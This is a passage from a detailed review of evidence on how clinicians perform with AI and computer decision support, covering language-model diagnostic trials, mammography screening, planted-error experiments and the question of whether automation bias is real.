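The two comparisons involve different cases. A doctor using the software does better than the software alone only if they keep a right answer despite wrong advice in more cases than they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Goddard's GPs kept about 52 right prescriptions despite wrong advice, but they also kept about 113 wrong ones despite right advice, so they got about 61 fewer cases right than the software alone.

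Very accurate software is hard to improve on. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and a program is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then in 100 cases only the doctor will be right in four and only the program will be right in 19. To match the program's accuracy, a doctor who rejects the wrong advice in all four of those cases must still accept about 79% of the right advice in the other 19.

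#### Two trials of language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a large gap of this kind. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

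Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison was not quite fair to the physicians. The researchers had refined a prompt for GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used the chatbot or used it less than once a month. The scoring also gave points for writing out the findings for and against each diagnosis, which language models do quickly and thoroughly. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting might explain why the physicians did not benefit more. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

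A later trial in Pakistan had a very different result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 licensed physicians completed up to six cases between December 2024 and May 2025. All had first taken 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognise the model's mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. Physicians with access to the newer model GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources. The model alone still outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points.

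Both groups in the Pakistani trial had the training, so the 29-point gap measures the effect of access to the model among trained physicians. The Pakistani researchers argue for AI education, but their trial can't show that training explains why its result differed from the American one. The Pakistani physicians without the model also scored far lower than their American counterparts. If the two scoring systems are at all comparable, the Pakistani physicians had much more room to gain, and the net-gain formula would predict a larger benefit for them.

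The physicians outscored the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said that those cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. But the physicians lost more by departing from the model in the other cases than they gained in these.

#### The wider evidence

The same pattern appears well beyond medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

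The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. For hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, a gain they could have made by adopting most of the AI's answers indiscriminately. For birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. Because the AI was less accurate than they were at this task, accepting its advice indiscriminately would have lowered their score, so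 they must have been picking out the better suggestions. Some of them had also seen descriptions of how accurate the AI was on different types of image, which would have made that easier.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this evidence understates how well people and AI could do together. In the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't find out when the AI tends to fail. Combinations did 0.12 better than the stronger partner in conditions with feedback and 0.17 worse in those without, but neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no experiment had varied the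 feedback itself. The criticism also applies to many of the clinical experiments. A GP who works through 20 scenarios once, without seeing the answers, has little chance to learn which advice to distrust.

Studies of newer AI show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had appeared in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, those for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes that the team's small manual checks missed, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain the pattern, because the results closely agree with those of the earlier, conventional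 analysis.

Reviews confined to medicine reached similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieved the full benefit of combining different sources of judgement. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

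Not every recent trial shows a deficit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between physicians with AI help and the AI alone, though the confidence interval was wide enough to include a substantial advantage for either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues improved clinicians' scores with a chatbot they had customised for collaboration (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*).

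Clinicians can also fail to benefit from advice because they rely on it too little. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet its help did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight (g in the net-gain formula was too low). Assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

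#### Would it be better to leave the doctor out?

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors concluded from such findings that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. In their article, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, they also said they expected autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

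The arithmetic supports part of this argument. When the AI is much more accurate than the doctor, the doctor has few errors to catch and many chances to overrule a correct answer. But the conclusion applies only where the AI is better on a clinic's actual cases, and the essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated ones. In a written case, someone has already chosen and recorded the relevant findings, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

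Another way to combine doctors and AI is to pool separate diagnoses from several doctors and several AI models, rather than have a doctor check an AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that such mixed groups were the most reliable in a study of written cases, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. Pooling preserves these differences because doctors don't have to decide whether to give up their answers after seeing the AI's.

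The task also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did relatively better at creating content than at choosing between options. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, thirty healthcare professionals rated AI drafts revised by a physician as more medically valid than texts written by a physician or an AI alone. Revising a draft lets a physician keep the good parts and fix the rest, which is not possible when choosing between two diagnoses.

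### Net effects in real care

Experiments with written cases cannot show whether computer advice makes patients healthier. Two large randomised trials, one in Kenyan clinics and one in Swedish breast screening, come closer to answering that question.

#### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma, rather than a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to read the notes as the officer types them and offers advice unprompted. The officer can accept, modify or ignore it.

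*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a promising initial study by Penda and OpenAI, evaluated an AI tool as a safety net to identify possible errors during live care. The study covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

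A randomised trial then measured patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients to the group with the tool and only 24 to the other.

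Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. Even a useful tool could not have prevented many failures, because there were only about 20 per 1,000 patients to begin with and many of those depended on events outside the clinic.

In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. These improvements fit the earlier study, but they did not lead to a measurable difference in how patients fared over two weeks.

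The experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which it issued when the notes suggested a serious mistake. They judged 92% of the alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's decision to follow the advice or not unjustified in 72% of cases. Since so few alerts were wrong, most of these decisions must have concerned good advice. Officers would therefore probably have provided better care if they had deferred to the tool more, and automation bias was not the main problem with these alerts.

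#### AI in Swedish breast screening

Two radiologists read each mammogram in Sweden's standard breast screening. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI assessed the images first, sent most to one radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. More than 105,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results for missed cancers and false alarms separately. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, so the radiologists with AI missed a smaller share of the cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

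Screening can also detect slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, by the margin the researchers had set in advance, but did not show that it was better.

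Earlier results showed a 29% increase in cancers detected at screening and a 44% reduction in the number of readings. At the very least, radiologists did about as well with little more than half the readings. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises these results, but its headline reverses the finding on interval cancers.

In MASAI, the AI decided which images needed a second radiologist and also marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot separate the effect of its marks from the effect of assigning second readers. The trial also didn't record what each radiologist thought before seeing the marks, so nobody knows how many cancers the marks helped radiologists find or how many correct judgements they led radiologists to abandon.

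## What deliberately wrong advice does to diagnoses

A radiologist who works with good software rarely sees it miss a cancer. If six in every 1,000 women screened have a detectable cancer and the software marks nine in ten of those cancers, the radiologist will read about 1,700 mammograms for each cancer it misses. Researchers use planted-error studies to avoid waiting for such misses. Some alter the software's output or invent it. Others search archives for cases in which real software failed, so the errors are genuine but far more common than in practice.

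### Cancers that the software failed to mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a tumour, so that the reader does not overlook them. In a large British trial, 50 readers read the mammograms of 180 women, once with CAD and once without. The software made no significant difference to how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But CAD had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one.

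In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) took more examples of CAD failures from the manufacturer's archive. They chose films from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. CAD had marked the right place on ten of the cancers, only wrong places on 11, and nothing on the other nine. Twenty readers from the earlier trial looked at the films with CAD's marks and decided which women to recall. Nobody told them that the software now missed two cancers in three. The researchers kept the rest of the set as similar to the trial's as they could, because readers who noticed the change might have used the marks differently.

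These readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers with CAD had recalled 76% in the trial. The low result could simply have meant that the films were hard, so the researchers added a comparison group they had not planned and gave 19 other readers the same films without any marks.

| CAD's marks on the films | Women with cancer recalled, readers with CAD | Women with cancer recalled, readers without CAD |
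|---|---|---|
| In the right place (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Only in the wrong place (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| None (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

The largest gap was for cancers with no marks anywhere on the films, and these misses are omission errors. Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see. Six senior readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and from their answers the researchers classed six of the 30 as undetectable. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it, so most of the gap remains.

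The researchers added the second group, which read without CAD, after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Poorer qualifications are unlikely to explain the CAD group's result, because that group included more radiologists (12 of 20, against six of 19). A difference in caution is more plausible. Readers without CAD also recalled more healthy women (14% against 10%) and more of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, though neither difference was statistically significant. A correct mark can hardly have made readers miss a cancer, so the nine-point gap on those cancers may mean that the second group was readier to recall anyone. Subtracting nine points from each of the other gaps leaves about 16 points for the unmarked cancers and about four for the wrongly marked ones. This rough correction suggests that most of the harm came from films that CAD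 left completely unmarked.

Alberdi and colleagues thought that readers might have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. They also thought that some readers might have seen something suspicious but decided it was harmless because CAD had not marked it. Those readers would have been using CAD as a diagnostic tool, although the manufacturer designed it only to draw attention to areas, not to judge them. Their behavior would also be closer to the strong form of automation bias, in which a person has contrary evidence but defers to the machine anyway.

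Either habit may have been reasonable, given what the readers knew. An earlier evaluation had found that CAD placed about two marks on each case, most of them false alarms, so an unmarked case was fairly unusual and less likely to have cancer. In the trial's three sets of films, between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases had cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 did. The readers seem to have kept using a rule from the trial that worked less well on the new set, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five had found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

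#### The same readers with and without CAD

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the original trial, in which each reader had seen every film with and without computer aid. They entered 2,889 paper reports into a database to see which spots on each film the readers had noticed. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed, in which an expert had identified 82 cancerous features.

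When CAD had marked a feature correctly, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to notice it with CAD than without, but when CAD had not, they were 4.7 points less likely to. The two effects cancelled out, so the trial found no effect on average even though readers were paying attention to the marks. False alarms had a larger influence. Readers were 12.3 points more likely to note a harmless area if CAD had marked it, and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious.

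The loss of 4.7 points is much smaller than the gap in the 2004 experiment and comes from a better comparison, with the same people on both sides and a lower share of missed cancers. One figure counts features noticed, while the other counts women recalled. A reader can recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere on the film, as happened in about one in seven recalls in the reanalysis. This may explain how a few readers in the 2004 experiment recalled women whose cancers the senior readers could not see.

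The average also hid differences between readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) ranked the 50 readers by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy films without CAD. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest (confidence interval 3 to 26 points), or about 13 of their 90 readings of those cancers.

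This result calls for caution because the researchers drew the lines between groups after looking at the data, and people selected for unusually good performance tend to do less well the next time, whatever the software does. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence. The 2008 analysis avoided the problem by ranking readers on both sessions together, and it also suggested some harm among the best 10 to 20%. These readers missed more features of moderate difficulty even when CAD had marked them correctly. The researchers suggest that the marks may distract very good readers, or that frequent false alarms may make these readers less suspicious of a doubtful spot when CAD marks it.

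Later research supports the main finding. *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of CAD's recommendations affects cancer detection, describes a consistent "over-reliance effect" in earlier experiments. Correct marks reduced the number of missed cancers, but when the software failed, people missed more cancers than they would have without it.

The problem persists with recent AI. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI marks while equipment tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases for less time and fixed their gaze less often. This is direct evidence that readers search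 less when the software has found nothing, although they may also have dismissed things they saw. The experiment had only ten readers, and here too the researchers had filled the set with errors.

### When the software suggests the wrong answer

A wrong suggestion, unlike a missing mark, gives the reader a specific answer to agree with. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong suggestions on 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating that determines what happens to the patient next. They believed that a new AI product had suggested the category shown beside each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

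The least experienced radiologists gave the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were correct for 81.3% and 24.8%, and the most experienced for 82.3% and 45.5%. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to Inside Precision Medicine, and Dratsch said it was surprising that even they did so much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

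The fall of 60 percentage points among the least experienced radiologists is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, so it includes any benefit from the right advice as well as the harm from the wrong advice. If they would have got 60% of the categories right on their own, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The experiment cannot show the actual split because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with unaided reading.

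With correct suggestions, all three groups scored about 80%. With wrong ones, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced. Either the cases with correct suggestions were easy for everyone, or the suggestions raised the less experienced to the level of the most experienced. If the 80% figures apply to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40 mammograms, the least experienced group got about 62% of those 40 right and the most experienced about 71%. Copying the system every time would have got 70% right.

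A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) in 20 cases, once with AI and once without. Where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings dropped from 63% without AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It did not change among very experienced readers.

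This study shows more cleanly that a false finding changes readers' minds, because each scan serves as its own comparison. Its results for experts are also more reassuring than those of the mammography experiment, but each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so "did not change" is not proof that experts are immune. The tasks also differ. A reader can check whether the artery flagged by the AI bulges, whereas choosing between two BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement.

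### Skin lesions

An earlier experiment had shown that experts could be misled. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Participants diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions, choosing among seven conditions, and then answered again with help from an AI model. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the model's estimated probability for each condition. Two other displays based on the same model, one showing only the probability that the lesion was malignant and the other showing similar images with known diagnoses, did not help.

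The researchers then made the model faulty by swapping its probabilities wherever it had put the right diagnosis first, so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis came first instead. Among the 155 participants in this comparison, the median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5% with the sound model and a loss of 6.3% with the faulty one. People at every level of experience did worse, including those with more than ten years.

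The participants' behaviour with the sound model helps to explain this. When they changed a diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the one the model ranked first, and they switched more often when the model gave that diagnosis a much higher probability than their own. This habit is sensible with a good model, but it misled them when the probabilities were swapped, because a swapped probability looks just as impressive as a genuine one. Tschandl and colleagues concluded that people who trust AI enough to benefit from it are also vulnerable when it fails.

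Confidence gave participants some protection from wrong advice. They changed 15% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 38% of the others, though the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered rather than by asking them. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident. Confident experts were usually right and gained nothing from the sound model, so the researchers suggest that they ignore it, which would also protect them from a faulty one.

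### Patients with respiratory failure

When AI models go wrong, they more often repeat the same kind of mistake, because they picked up a misleading shortcut from their training data, than make random errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) built such shortcuts on purpose in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

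The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, describes three biased versions of the model. One always gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Another did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third for lung disease if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each version gave the ordinary model's predictions for the other two diseases. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with the ordinary model and three with a biased one.

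Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Because the experiment measured unaided accuracy, these figures separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice, which the mammography experiment could not do.

The researchers also tested whether heatmaps, a popular remedy, would help clinicians recognize a biased model. Half of the clinicians saw a heatmap on the X-ray, as in the radiography experiment. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased model's heatmap could highlight irrelevant features such as the low bone density of patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Accuracy with a biased model still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians had the heatmaps. This was a 2.3-point improvement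 over biased advice without heatmaps, which could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), though the interval includes improvements large enough to be useful.

Jabbour has pointed out that an explanation is useful only to someone who understands it. A hospital doctor who sees a bright patch over the ribs on a heatmap may not realize that the model is responding to age. In one experiment, heatmaps added little even when the advice was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

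### A language model with errors added

The systems in these experiments gave a mark, a category or a set of probabilities, but a language model can also give reasons for a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues studied the effect of such answers in a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026).

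The participants were 44 physicians who, like those in Qazi's earlier trial, had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

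Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received the altered recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for physicians who received the altered recommendations and 90.5% for the others.

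These averages include three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the three altered cases, where the adjusted gap was about 28 points. On the same assumption, the physicians given flawed advice still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases. Some had not looked at the recommendation, and others presumably looked and rejected it. Across all six cases, they did much better than they would have by copying the advice, which was wrong half the time.

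The trial therefore gives strong evidence that wrong advice from a language model makes physicians' diagnoses worse than right advice does. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether using the model was better or worse than working without it. For example, if these physicians would have got 60% of the diagnoses right alone, even the altered recommendations helped them overall, but if they would have got 85% right, the altered recommendations harmed them.

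Qazi's earlier trial does not provide a reliable baseline. Physicians without a language model scored 42.6% there, well below 73.3%, but the difference can't be credited to the flawed advice because there is no evidence that the two sets of cases were equally hard. An older Japanese trial, described in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, had a more useful design. Half of its 22 physicians read 16 cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half read them without it. The list omitted the right diagnosis in eight of the cases, so the researchers could compare both good and bad lists with no list.

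Qazi's 2025 trial also cannot show whether training helps, because all the physicians received it, as they did in the earlier trial. In a published reply, Zwaan and colleagues questioned whether the result shows a bias towards machines. Qazi has since tested whether warnings help.

GPT-4o is well behind current models, but this matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial measured how physicians respond to a well-written mistake, not how often the model makes one. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but there is no obvious reason physicians would find the remaining ones easier to spot, and they might find them harder.

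### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than in most working systems. It made up 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography experiment and half of the recommendations for the altered group in Qazi's trial. The average harm depends on this proportion, and Jabbour's results allow a rough calculation of how much. Half of the six AI cases in that experiment used a biased model, and clinicians' accuracy fell by about four points on average across all six. If biased predictions had affected only one case in 20, the same reactions would have raised average accuracy by about two points. The gain and the harm would cancel out if about one case in five were affected, or one in three with heatmaps.

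This calculation assumes that clinicians would react to a bad prediction in the same way however rare such predictions were. That is doubtful, because frequent errors may make people more cautious. Planted errors could therefore exaggerate the total harm while understating how likely a clinician is to follow any single mistake. The readers in the 2004 CAD experiment had learned to rely on the software when it was working better, and they did badly when its performance declined.

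The effect of wrong advice depends on which errors are chosen as well as how many. Tschandl's team swapped in a random wrong diagnosis, which may sometimes have been absurd and easy to dismiss. A real system's mistakes are often near misses that a person might also make. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the cancers CAD missed tended to be those that readers missed without it. If users would already get many of those cases wrong, they have fewer right answers to lose, so studies that place errors at random may overstate the harm to accuracy. But users also have less reason to trust their own judgement over the machine's on hard cases, so they may abandon a larger share of the right answers they do have.

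*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. This is more precise than counting every wrong answer, but it can still overcount, because some trainees would have chosen a tempting wrong answer without the AI's suggestion.

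Test conditions also change how people read films. Half of the women in the 2004 CAD experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 at an ordinary screening clinic. Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which radiologists' accuracy on test films was only weakly related to their accuracy at work. Readers with and without CAD saw the same films, so the high proportion of cancers can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, but it may have affected the size of that difference. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility of a similar problem in clinics, where radiologists may shift their threshold for recall without realising it when AI sorts women by risk and sends them a batch with many cancers.

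Qazi's cases were fictitious and Jabbour's came from real patients, but clinicians in both studies could not examine anyone, order another test or see how the patient was doing the next morning. Any of these might have shown them that the advice was wrong. But ordinary work also brings interruptions and fatigue, which leave less time for checking. Researchers cannot ethically measure the effect in practice by giving doctors dangerous advice about real patients.

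Simulation can reproduce some of what written cases lack, such as the chance to go back to the patient and check before prescribing. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, researchers put intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, patient records and an experimenter playing the bedside nurse. The doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for the next hour. Some of the AI recommendations they saw were safe and others were unsafe.

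## Bias towards machines or the ordinary effect of bad information

Clinicians of many kinds have done worse when researchers gave them wrong advice, but this alone does not establish that they are biased towards automation, as is usually concluded. Some would have made the same mistake unaided, and a colleague giving the same advice might have misled others just as easily. A doctor who relies on a system with a good record will also sometimes repeat its errors without having judged badly.

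### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

Cases that software gets wrong are often hard for clinicians too, so a clinician who errs after wrong advice might have made the same error without it. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers need to know how often clinicians make that error unaided. Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

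Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments that had a comparison group. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 primary care physicians ten written cases with ECGs, and half of the physicians also received a computer report on each ECG. Tsai ran a similar experiment in 2003 with 30 internal medicine residents. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, showed 105 residents a single ECG, with or without an incorrect computer report. Sowan presented the fourth experiment in 2006, in which pediatric intensive care nurses checked infusion pumps against doctors' orders.

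| Experiment | What Goddard counted as an error | With the computer's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | Agreeing with a wrong ECG report | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai | Misreading a finding that the computer also got wrong | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern | Misreading the ECG or choosing the wrong treatment | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan | Missing a wrongly programmed pump | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
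| All four | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Clinicians were about a quarter more likely to make an error with wrong advice than without it (pooled risk ratio 1.26, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). About four in five of the errors in the group with advice would therefore have happened anyway.

The effect of misleading computer advice on physicians' error rates varies greatly from case to case. For one of Hillson's three misleading reports, 16 of 21 physicians agreed with the computer, while eight of 19 reached the same wrong conclusion without a report. For the other two, physicians agreed with the computer 39 times out of 42, but those without a report made the same mistake 32 times out of 38, so the high rate of agreement is weak evidence of automation bias.

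A count of all errors can also understate the influence of advice, because some people who would have made a different error make the computer's error instead. Goddard's thesis records that Tsai's residents wrongly agreed with the computer 67.7% of the time when they saw its report and 34.6% when they did not. These percentages match 63 of the 93 wrong readings made with the report and 27 of the 78 made without it. If they do refer to those readings, errors that matched the computer's more than doubled, from 27 to 63, while other errors fell from 51 to 30. The pooled ratio counts both kinds of error together, so it misses most of this change.

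Two of the four rows in the table have problems. Goddard's text gives 56 and 49 as the numbers of wrong interpretations in Southern and Arnsten's experiment, but those are the sizes of the two groups. Her pooled analysis uses totals of 112 and 98, twice those sizes. She seems to have counted each resident twice, once for reading the ECG and once for choosing a treatment, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If so, 28 residents with the computer's report misread the ECG and 17 chose the wrong treatment, compared with 20 and 5 without it. These numbers match the percentages that Southern and Arnsten published.

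In Sowan's experiment, the computerised orders were correct and nurses had to notice that the pump settings did not match them, so it did not test the effect of wrong advice. In a later paper on a similar simulation, *Impact of computerized orders for pediatric continuous drug infusions*, Sowan, Gaffoor and colleagues (2010) linked the high error rate to manual calculations and inconsistent use of the computerised orders, which suggests that, if anything, these nurses relied on the computer too little.

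The risk ratio is about 1.22 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.40) if we leave out Sowan's experiment and count each of Southern and Arnsten's residents only once, for the ECG reading. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because each doctor in the other two experiments contributed several readings. The effect remains after these corrections, but the evidence for it is now three small ECG studies, the latest from 2009. Jabbour's much larger experiment on respiratory failure is better evidence, because it compared biased advice with no advice.

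#### A wrong report that changed the treatment

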